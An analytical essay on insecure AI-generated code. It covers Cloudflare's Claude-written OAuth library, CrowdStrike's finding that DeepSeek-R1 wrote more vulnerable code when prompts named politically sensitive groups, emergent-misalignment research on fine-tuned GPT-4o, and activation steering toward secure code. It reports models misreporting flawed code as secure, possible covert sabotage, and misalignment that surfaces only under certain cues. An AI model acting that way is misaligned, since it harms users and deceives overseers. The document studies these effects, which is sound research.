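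To find out why the address check is missing, one would start with the first version of the code that handled permission requests and the prompt that led to it. If the prompt asked for the check and Claude left it out, Claude failed to follow an instruction. If the prompt didn't mention it, Varda may have assumed that Claude would take it from the standard. Or a later change may have removed a check that Claude wrote, in which case an early review could have been sound. That change might be harder to date than to find, because Varda's later cleanup of the history altered its timestamps.

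None of this would explain why nobody noticed the missing check. A prompt records what someone asked for but not what they assumed. It also doesn't show why Claude left out a requirement that any description of OAuth is likely to include. Running the old prompts again would help only a little because, as *Insecure by design* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues) points out, a model can produce different code each time it receives the same prompt. Repeated runs could show how often the model omits the check, but not what happened in the original run.

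The history also records much less about the reviewing than about the prompting. On the first day, one developer made 21 commits directly to the main copy of the code, and the log shows no sign of a code review. An engineer could have read the code carefully without leaving a trace, but an outsider can't tell from the log whether anyone compared the handling of return addresses with the standard, or who did.

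Cloudflare's engineers may have overlooked the missing check because of how they reviewed the code. According to the readme, they compared every line with the standard, which is a good way to find lines that are wrong but not checks that are missing. To find missing checks, a reviewer has to take each requirement in the standard and look for the code that meets it. It isn't clear from the readme whether the engineers also did this.

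That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers also missed a flaw that was visible in the source. From the first commit, the code that generated random token IDs made some results slightly more likely than others. The bias was probably too small for an attacker to exploit, but it is a classic mistake, and a specialist who read the code soon after its release spotted it.

### Whose mistake was it?

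Cloudflare's advisory ends with an unusual note saying that the library's author "knew what he was doing but flubbed it". According to the note, he was well aware of the requirement and "thought about it a lot while designing the library", but somehow forgot to make sure that the check was in the code.

If we take this candid admission at face value, the author knew the standard. His "somehow" leaves the rest mostly unexplained. People's accounts of their own lapses can also be wrong, just as a model's self-report can.

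The note is also more about responsibility than cause. Varda has said that Cloudflare requires the engineer directing an AI to fully understand and take responsibility for any code it writes. Under that rule, the missing check was his mistake, even if Claude wrote the faulty function and he had explicitly asked for the check.

Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* puts more of the blame on how the code was produced. Ory argues that AI generates code so quickly that it overloads expert reviewers, who must build a detailed understanding of code that may change significantly after the next prompt. Ory sells competing OAuth software, so it has an interest in discouraging people from generating their own. But its argument doesn't depend on the reviewers being careless or unqualified, and it places Cloudflare's security experts in the top 1% of the industry.

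The two accounts are compatible. A programmer who plans a check and writes the code themselves may notice if they leave it out. Varda had the requirement in mind while Claude wrote the code, so he could have gone on believing that the check existed. He has also said that prompting Claude felt more like writing code than like reviewing a colleague's. Although he was best placed to spot the omission, he may have read the code as its author would, expecting the check to be there.

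This is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt that AI made the difference. Programmers also forget checks in code they write themselves. More than a year before Cloudflare released its library, Innocenti (2023) reported vulnerabilities in how existing OAuth systems checked return addresses, and traced them to parts of the standard that don't fully specify the check. Unclear wording doesn't excuse Cloudflare's omission, since the library's author says he knew the rule, but the study shows that this part of OAuth was already a source of vulnerabilities before Claude could have been responsible.

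Varda's time estimate doesn't settle the question either. Writing the library by hand over several weeks would have given him more chances to remember the check and to make other mistakes. Nobody wrote a version by hand, so we can't compare the two.

### Do developers trust their own reviews too much?

Studies of many developers could show whether the Cloudflare case is typical. In *Insecure by design*, a January 2026 briefing paper, Glas and colleagues draw on several such studies and conclude that developers tend to overestimate their ability to evaluate an AI's code. Their main evidence is a 2024 interview study by Klemmer and colleagues, in which developers were confident they could catch mistakes and security flaws. According to Glas and colleagues, the developers' performance did not match this confidence.

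They also cite a 2023 Stanford University study by Perry and colleagues as evidence of another kind of overconfidence, misplaced trust in the AI. Developers often assumed that the AI "knows better" and saw its code as more secure or of higher quality than code written by people, which made them less likely to question it.

Glas and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest for inexperienced programmers, who may treat code as good enough once it works. In their example, GPT-4o wrote a function for uploading files to a website. It worked, but it let users save files outside the intended folder, overwrite other people's files or upload a harmful program. A beginner who tested it with a photo would have seen nothing wrong. Experienced developers are more aware of such risks, but the researchers think even they can trust the AI too much.

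This evidence is weaker than the confident conclusion suggests. The briefing paper includes no experiment of its own. Interviews are a good way to learn how confident people feel, but to learn how many flaws they miss, researchers have to give reviewers code with known flaws and count how many they find. To blame the AI for any shortfall, researchers would also need a comparison group reviewing human-written code with similar flaws.

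The studies are also old for this field. The Stanford participants used assistants that predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Varda used, which is itself long out of date. It isn't clear how better models would change the result. They leave fewer flaws for a reviewer to miss, but a reviewer who nearly always sees good code may also have less reason to look hard. Plenty of flaws remain, since even the newest flagship models have not closed the functionality-security gap.

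Cloudflare's engineers didn't accept the code just because an AI wrote it. Varda began as a sceptic and repeatedly caught serious mistakes. Cloudflare also had a clear rule about who was responsible for reviewing AI-written code, which Glas and colleagues complain that many organisations lack.

Overconfidence in the review is a more plausible explanation. Version 0.0.5 added the missing check, but its readme still said that experts had thoroughly reviewed every line.

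## DeepSeek-R1 and models trained on insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote unsafe code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, even though the subjects had no bearing on the programming. Anyone could have found the missing check in Cloudflare's library by comparing the library with the OAuth standard, but nobody could find this problem by reading one program, because it appeared only in averages over many.

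### How CrowdStrike ran the test

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They left the tasks unchanged and varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's request. The plain version described the model only as a helpful assistant that writes code. Other versions also specified the type of customer the code was for, mentioned a place or group, or did both.

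The researchers combined each of these 121 configurations with all 50 tasks, which gave 6,050 prompts. They sent each prompt five times because a model's output varies, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the full open-weight model themselves instead of using DeepSeek's app or online service, so any filters that DeepSeek adds there can't explain the results.

Another AI model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person also scored 85 of the programs. The judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time, with about eight mistakes. If such mistakes are equally common for every system prompt, they will mostly make a real difference harder to detect, not create a false one. But a false difference could appear if political names in the code affected the judge's scores, and CrowdStrike doesn't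 give separate accuracy figures for programs with and without a political context.

CrowdStrike also describes no functional tests. Unlike CWEval or SusVibes, its study therefore can't show how much of the working code was flawed.

### A rise of 8.2 percentage points

With no added context, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable, which was not unusually high. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a rate of 16% for a Western open-weight model in the same study. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%.

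That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, "up to 50%". VentureBeat then ran the headline *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, which is misleading. CrowdStrike counted vulnerable programs, not bugs, and the figure comes from one context, not from political subjects in general. "Injects" also suggests an intention that CrowdStrike considers unlikely. The judge found no severe vulnerability in almost three quarters of the programs, though a hurried reader of the headline might conclude that half were unsafe.

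These percentages come from fairly small samples. Each context had 250 programs, from fifty tasks repeated five times, so 27.2% is 68 programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the context made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison chosen in advance, but CrowdStrike could make about 120 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four gaps this large.

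CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. This is better evidence if it combines results from several kinds of customer, but CrowdStrike doesn't name its statistical test or publish the rates. Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad result, and assumed that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan customers were lower.

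The plain prompt also may not be the right comparison for the Tibetan one. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats earlier figures that CrowdStrike gave the *Washington Post*. In those figures, R1's code for an industrial control system was flawed 22.8% of the time in the ordinary case and 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. If the earlier and later figures are comparable, which is uncertain, mentioning an industrial control system accounted for nearly half of the increase from the plain prompt to the Tibetan one, and mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points.

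The Islamic State result is much larger, but it is less informative about Chinese politics. People in most countries would want a model to be reluctant to help that group, although they would probably prefer that it refuse rather than write faulty code.

Even if we accept the whole increase for Tibet, it doesn't show which programs the context made worse. About 48 of the 68 vulnerable programs would be expected without the mention of Tibet. If mentioning Tibet never prevented a flaw, it caused the flaws in roughly 20 of the 68, or 30%, and CrowdStrike reports nothing in the code that distinguishes those 20 from the rest.

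### Did the published examples work?

CrowdStrike describes two of R1's programs in detail, one of which didn't run. That program was meant to handle PayPal payments in PHP, a programming language for websites. Without the added context, R1 wrote a version that CrowdStrike considered secure and ready for use. When the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, used an unsafe method to read users' data and wrote invalid PHP.

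R1 nevertheless described this code as a "secure foundation" that followed "PayPal's best practices". Any attempt to run the program would have exposed the error in this assurance, so the example is a poor illustration of a hidden vulnerability.

In the second, better example, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community, using a longer prompt that contained several politically sensitive terms. R1 produced a complete, functional site with a sign-up form, properly protected passwords and a panel where administrators could manage accounts. But the site never checked who was logged in, so any visitor could open the administrators' panel and see users' private data. Like the lookup that lacked an owner condition, the site worked but didn't limit who could use it.

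CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities in every version. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected the passwords badly or not at all. CrowdStrike also asked for a football fan club's website, and those versions had much less serious flaws. This was a follow-up to the main experiment, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how many sites it compared or how it measured seriousness.

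R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. In some, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line apology. These refusals are better evidence that politics affects how R1 responds to programming tasks than the vulnerability scores are, because counting refusals requires no judgement about security.

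### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried several ways of reproducing CrowdStrike's result, and none worked. In the main attempt, 85% of R1's programs were vulnerable even without a political context, which left less room for a context to increase the rate. gersonkroiz also used a set of tasks from the benchmark CyberSecEval 4, with static analysis instead of an AI judge, and saw no noticeable difference between two sensitive contexts and a control.

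In the post, gersonkroiz is cautious about what this means, having no background in security and having had to guess at details that CrowdStrike left out. For example, gersonkroiz counted a score of 3 or more as vulnerable, but CrowdStrike doesn't say what threshold it used. Readers who looked at the raw output agreed that R1 was writing a lot of insecure code.

A third test of R1 found a much lower baseline. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) ran two static analysers on code from several models, and they flagged only 1.8% of R1's programs. R1's measured rate of vulnerable code has therefore been 1.8%, 19% or 85%, depending on the tasks and how the code was judged. An effect of 8.2 points is small compared with these differences, and a different method could easily miss it.

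*SecDrift* mainly tested whether ordinary industrial contexts affect the security of generated code. The researchers compared neutral requests with ones set in eight sectors, including banking, healthcare and nuclear power. The analysers flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the others. The difference was not significant, and no sector stood out. However, R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts. The analysers also missed many vulnerabilities. When the researchers read 90 programs in categories where the tools had found nothing, 24 were vulnerable.

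*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) similarly reports no systematic pattern in security warnings about code from two American models across different descriptions of the user. Neither study used politically sensitive terms, so they don't contradict CrowdStrike, but they make it less likely that irrelevant details in general make code less secure.

Two US-focused studies tested newer Chinese models and did find differences. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which used prompts much like CrowdStrike's, found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US federal agency. Their vulnerability scores rose by 130%, 20% and 5%. The fourth model's score stayed the same, and the one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not get worse. Booz Allen found no backdoors, which are secret ways into a program added on purpose.

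There are reasons to be cautious about this study. Booz Allen is a contractor for the US government. The study scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs because the models often refused, and if a model refuses different tasks for different customers, the remaining programs are not a fair comparison. A theory that Chinese models write worse code for China's rivals would also have to explain why, according to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers in CrowdStrike's tests.

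The second study, by the company Hirundo, tested Qwen3-Coder by attacking the apps it built. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. This is also a relative figure. A Japanese news article on the study, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%, a difference of 11 points. Asking the model for secure code did not solve the problem.

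Hirundo then edited the model to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the edited model built working apps as often as the original. This goes further than CrowdStrike's study, since Hirundo changed the model and observed the effect. But the edit may have changed more than the model's politics, so the result doesn't establish that politics caused the gap. Hirundo also sells this kind of editing.

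### What might have caused it

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but it offers a conjecture. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. R1 may then have come to associate names such as Falun Gong with negative qualities. When one of these names appeared in a system prompt, the association could have affected everything R1 wrote, including its code. The flaws would then be a side effect, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to produce them.

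Tom's Hardware lists other explanations that the *Washington Post* considered. R1 might be sabotaging people whom Beijing regards as enemies. DeepSeek might have tried harder to please American customers. Or the training data might contain less high-quality code from places like Tibet than from the United States. DeepSeek had not replied to the *Post*'s questions.

Any of these could produce a higher rate of flaws for Tibet, so the rates alone aren't enough to choose between them. The training-data explanation seems weak for Falun Gong and the Islamic State, which aren't regions with their own programming traditions. Sabotage would require R1 to treat the flaws as a means of doing harm, and CrowdStrike reports no such reasoning.

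CrowdStrike suggested that R1's behaviour might be a case of emergent misalignment, which researchers had found earlier that year in models they deliberately trained on insecure code.

### Training a model on undisclosed flaws

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. Their dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each followed by an answer containing vulnerable code. The users did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

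After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, meaning they went against what developers and users want. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the wider misbehaviour appeared even though the training examples contained only flawed code.

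They also fine-tuned two control models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that neither showed the same effect. The educational control also learned from insecure code and differed mainly in the request, which suggests that the model had learned something from giving people dangerous code without telling them, and not just from the code.

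This experiment supports only part of CrowdStrike's conjecture. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and got bad behaviour on other subjects, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that training on political subjects led to insecure code, and only when certain names appeared. The experiment makes it more believable that narrow training can have side effects in unrelated areas, but it didn't test the effect CrowdStrike proposes. That would require comparing R1 before and after the supposed political training, and CrowdStrike had only the finished model.

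### What changed inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the internal change that produced the misbehaviour. They reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct code and good advice did not produce it.

They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, each with a fixed direction d and an activity f. They trained it on activations from the model underlying GPT-4o, because they expected the important features to have formed before any fine-tuning. The comparison then had four steps:

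1. They gave the same 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. For each feature, they calculated the change in its average activity, Δᵢ = (average fᵢ after) − (average fᵢ before).
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased the most.
3. They steered the original model along dᵢ, to see whether feature i produced misaligned answers. They also steered the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction, to see whether this suppressed them. They limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
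4. For the ten features with the strongest effects, they looked at the passages of text in which each was most active.

The third step makes this a causal test. A feature could become more active after fine-tuning without contributing to the misbehaviour, much as a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use.

The most influential feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several other features were associated with sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering away from it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked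 less well on a model trained to give bad legal information.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation. During its original training, a language model learns to imitate many sorts of people from text by and about them. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever makes the new examples more likely. A malicious or careless character would be more likely to provide flawed code without a warning, so training on such code strengthens that character. The model then shows the character's other habits too, including in conversations about money or medicine.

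Some of the evidence for this comes from an experiment in which the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for writing insecure code, without giving it examples to copy. Afterwards, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Since a reward is only a number and can't describe a persona, this suggests that the model already had some representation of such a character and that the training made it more prominent.

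The researchers acknowledge that their test was easier than looking for an unknown problem. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that reliably produced it. They also compared a model before and after a short period of fine-tuning, so they had relatively few changes to search through. Investigating R1 would be harder, since its supposed political training may have been longer and mixed with everything else it learned.

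The toxic persona is also only part of the explanation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that had become less active after fine-tuning. Strengthening some of these made the models behave well again. But many of them caused little misbehavior when weakened in the original model, so losing a good trait is not simply the same change as gaining a bad one.

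*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the comparison to cancel out changes that come just from training on a particular subject, which makes the changes specific to bad examples easier to find. People still have to choose among the features by reading descriptions of them, so they may find the kind of character they expect.

### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

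A little more training initially seemed to fix the problem. OpenAI took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, it no longer gave misaligned answers to the test questions. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead worked nearly as well.

Later experiments showed that a model can pass such tests and still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the usual questions both plainly and with an instruction to answer in a code-like format.

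| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A tester who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the models were nearly harmless. In the code-like format, even models trained on 5% insecure code showed some misalignment. This fits an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training code was insecure, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. They thought the feature could serve as an early warning. Dubiński's results suggest that it may also have been detecting misalignment that the test questions missed.

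Some models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations were still misaligned when the question contained cues related to code. Even the educational control dataset led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers, but only if the question included something from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was for education.

These models are closer to CrowdStrike's account of R1 than the original experiment is, because a seemingly unimportant phrase changes their behaviour. But the phrases worked because they resembled the examples of bad behaviour in the training data, and CrowdStrike couldn't check whether anything in R1's training linked Tibet or Falun Gong to bad behaviour.

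Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this came from differences in answer length. When the researchers removed those differences, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour. OpenAI's quick correction might have a similar explanation, though OpenAI used a different model and different data.

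There is also no agreed explanation for why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says that the competing theories rest on different combinations of code, data and models, so nobody can test them against each other. The toxic persona feature mediates much of the misbehaviour in GPT-4o, but this doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning strengthens that feature instead of just teaching the model to write worse code.

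### Can a persona explain a missing login check?

Most of these experiments measured how models answer questions about subjects such as money, politics and health, which is a poor guide to the security of their code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed several models during fine-tuning and found that, in the runs that led to emergent misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping the training at that point would produce a model that behaved normally in conversation but wrote insecure code.

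OpenAI got a similar result when it tried to realign GPT-4o. Training on secure code and training on health advice both removed nearly all of the misaligned answers, but the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice mainly suppressed the wider misbehaviour and undid less of the original training.

Betley and colleagues trained their models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which explains why the models write insecure code in general but not why a particular function has a particular flaw. Wang's features don't explain that either, because Wang's team chose them for their effect on conversations and averaged their activity over many answers.

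We know even less about the Uyghur website. R1's weights are public, so an investigator could run the prompt again and look for a feature like the toxic persona. Finding one would show something about R1's state while it wrote the site, but not that the feature caused the missing login check. R1 also wrote flawed sites for football fans, so it might have left out the check anyway. To test for a cause, the investigator would have to change the feature and see whether R1 then includes the check. A feature that represents code security would be a better place to start than one that represents villains.

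## A direction for security inside code models

In March 2026, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security reported that they had found a representation of code security in several code-writing models. Their paper, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, concluded that such models are "often aware of vulnerabilities" while they write insecure code. If so, some flaws would occur because the model failed to use information it had, and a small, well-timed intervention might be enough to fix the code.

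The researchers found a direction, and pushing models along it made their code somewhat safer. It is much less clear whether the models were aware of anything.

### From pairs of snippets to a direction

The study starts from a public dataset of artificial examples, with over 400 pairs in each of Python, C++ and Java, each pairing a vulnerable snippet with a corrected version. In one Python pair, both snippets list the files in a folder that the user names. The vulnerable one joins the user's text to a command and gives the operating system the whole string, so the user can add other commands. The corrected one passes the user's text separately from the command, much as placeholders do in a database query.

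The researchers turned these pairs into a direction in four steps:

1. They put both snippets into one prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and asked the model to choose one.
2. They filled in the answer themselves, once with the letter of the secure snippet and once with the letter of the insecure one.
3. They recorded the model's activations at the answer letter, at each layer.
4. They subtracted the insecure activations from the secure ones and averaged the result over all pairs.

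As a formula, the direction at a given layer is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, sᵢ) − h(xᵢ, uᵢ)].

N is the number of pairs, and Σᵢ sums over them. For pair i, xᵢ is the prompt, sᵢ is the letter of the secure snippet, and uᵢ is the letter of the insecure snippet. The activations after the model reads the prompt and the secure letter are h(xᵢ, sᵢ). Averaging the differences gives the same v as subtracting the insecure average from the secure average, so researchers call this the difference-of-means method.

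The secure snippet was (A) in about half of the prompts, because otherwise v would partly have represented the difference between the letters A and B. The method needs little data, since the direction from the first 50 pairs was about 99% aligned with the one from the whole dataset.

To measure how well some activations h line up with v, the researchers used cosine similarity:

cos(v, h) = (v · h) / (‖v‖ ‖h‖).

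The product v · h comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if v and h point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If h is (3, 1) after the secure letter and (1, 1) after the insecure one, the difference is (2, 0). If a second pair gives a difference of (2, −2), then v is the average of the two differences, (2, −1). Code with activations (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with v, and code with activations (−1, 2) has a cosine of −0.8.

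The evidence for the word "aware" comes from applying this measure to each token, or small piece of text, in a program. Wendlinger and colleagues give an example with two functions that store passwords, one using the outdated MD5 method. The three tokens with the highest cosines are all in the safe function, and the three with the lowest are all in the MD5 function.

### One direction or many?

The researchers studied six models. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are general-purpose, while Code Llama 7B, StarCoder2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite specialise in code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite has 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the others have 7 or 8 billion.

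They looked most closely at Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first direction mainly reflected whether the answer was A or B. The second separated secure from insecure answers clearly at layer 15, but much less so at layers 5 and 25. The letters contain no information about security, so by layer 15 the model must have linked each letter to something about its snippet.

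The researchers then compared directions from different languages. They also built a direction for functional correctness by adding subtle bugs to working programs. The table gives the cosines at layer 15 for the five models they compared.

| Model | Security, Python and C++ | Security, Python and Java | Security, C++ and Java | Security and correctness, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
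| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Code Llama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

With 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. The security directions for different languages therefore overlap a great deal, even in Llama 3.1. The directions for security and correctness barely overlap in that model but overlap noticeably in DeepSeek-Coder. No value in the last column is negative, so pushing a model toward security should not automatically push it away from correct code.

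Some of the difference between languages may come from the examples used to build the directions. The secure and insecure Java snippets differ in length by an average of 159 characters, so a direction built from them could partly represent length. The direction also depends on the choice of dataset. When the researchers built the Python direction from two other datasets, the cosines between the three versions were 0.92 to 0.95 for StarCoder2 but only 0.58 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1.

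They also tested whether Llama's activations distinguish types of flaw. They used a simple classifier to sort insecure snippets into four groups, such as memory errors and poor input checks, from only a two-number summary of the activations. It did best at layer 14, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72 out of 1. The researchers say the types become distinct in later layers than security in general does, around layers 20 to 25, but their classifier scored only 0.44 to 0.48 at those layers.

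A flaw can have a similar direction in every language without sharing that direction with other flaws. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs covering ten cryptographic mistakes in four languages. In five models, the directions for the same mistake in different languages had average cosines of 0.61 to 0.69, while those for different mistakes in the same language averaged only 0.10 to 0.13. Replacing a broken hash function and lengthening a key are both security repairs, but the models represent them mostly in different ways. A single average over many kinds of flaw keeps the small part they share.

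### Steering six models toward security

To steer a model, Wendlinger and colleagues replace h with h + αv at one layer. They pick the layer where adding v most often changes the model's choice between the two snippets, which is layer 12 or 13 for most of the models and layer 15 for StarCoder2. They add v at every token, including those in the prompt, with α = 1. They use the Python direction whatever language the model is writing. The addition takes almost no computing time and requires no retraining.

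In one example, Llama 3.1 completes a function that records a stock order in a database. It writes a query with placeholders when steered toward security, and puts the user's text directly into the query when steered the other way.

For a fuller test, the researchers used CodeGuard+, a benchmark with 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python. Functional tests check whether each program works. Two static analysers, which can make mistakes, then look for vulnerabilities, and a program fails if either flags it. The table gives results before and after steering.

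| Model | Working | Working and secure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9% → 53.1% | 33.0% → 34.9% | 19.9 → 18.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% | 26.2 → 25.9 points |
| Mistral | 73.2% → 76.5% | 44.2% → 48.7% | 29.0 → 27.8 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% | 27.5 → 24.1 points |
| Code Llama | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% | 26.0 → 17.5 points |
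| StarCoder2 | 73.0% → 72.9% | 45.5% → 46.4% | 27.5 → 26.5 points |

Every model wrote more code that was both working and secure, although StarCoder2's gain is within the margin of error. The functionality-security gap in the last column, which can be calculated from the other two, is less encouraging. Llama 3.1's gap barely changed, because nearly all of its gain came from writing more code that worked. This is strange, because the model's security direction has almost nothing in common with its correctness direction. In Code Llama, steering improved security as intended. Slightly fewer programs worked, but many more of those were secure.

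With stronger steering (α = 3), the analysers found fewer vulnerabilities in Llama 3.1's code, but the model's score for working and secure code fell to 48.4%, below its starting score.

### How steering compares with other methods

The researchers compared steering with three other ways of getting safer code. Constrained decoding uses rules that developers write by hand to force the model to include certain pieces of text and avoid others. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on examples of secure code. The simplest method is to put a comment emphasising security at the top of the file.

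Constrained decoding beat steering on CodeGuard+ for both models used in the comparison. With Llama 3.1, it raised the share of programs that were both working and secure to 59.2%, compared with 52.9% for steering. With DeepSeek-Coder, the shares were 62.4% and 60.3%. Combining the two methods did better than either alone, at 61.6% for Llama 3.1 and 63.5% for DeepSeek-Coder. However, constrained decoding had an advantage because its inventors also made the benchmark. Its rules also have to be rewritten for each new kind of task.

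SafeCoder and steering scored about the same on Mistral, at 49.0% and 48.7%. (The paper's own comparison lists 42.2% for steered Mistral, but that row repeats the figures for unsteered Code Llama.) On Code Llama, SafeCoder scored 25.5% because most of its programs no longer worked. The security comment had a similar effect on StarCoder2, which often wrote only more comments.

The researchers also used CWEval, which doesn't rely on static analysers. These are the shares of programs that both worked and were secure:

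| Model | Unchanged | Steering | Constrained decoding | SafeCoder | Security comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 13.6% | 16.8% | 15.9% | – | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 16.8% | 20.1% | 19.2% | – | 17.0% |
| Code Llama | 19.0% | 20.1% | – | 4.6% | 13.1% |
| Mistral | 17.0% | 18.9% | – | 12.1% | 11.8% |

Here steering was the best single method for all four models. The gain can't be an artefact of static analysis, but it is small, at 1.1 to 3.3 points. Even with steering, 55% of Llama 3.1's working programs were unsafe, down from 59%, as were 51% of DeepSeek-Coder's, down from 60%.

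The comment does better than steering if the model gets ten attempts. Code Llama then produced at least one working and secure program on 51.0% of tasks with the comment and 41.7% with steering. So the model could often write a secure solution when asked, but it seldom did so on a given attempt.

### A separate correction for each flaw

A group led from Carnegie Mellon University had tried something similar the year before. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) asked whether models lack knowledge about vulnerabilities or whether prompts fail to bring it out.

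They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder whether a piece of code had a particular weakness. The prompt included a description of the weakness and four solved examples. The 7B model was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a linear probe on its activations was right 79% of the time. The 14B model was right 40% of the time, partly because it often failed to give a usable answer, while a probe on its activations was right 82% of the time.

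These probe results are impressive but imprecise. The accuracies for individual weaknesses are all multiples of 10%, which suggests the researchers tested each probe on only about ten samples.

Their next step was to use the probes while the model writes. They made a separate correction for each of nine weaknesses. After every token, the probe for weakness j checks the model's activations h. If it detects a risk, the system makes the change

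h ← h + α(t)vⱼ,

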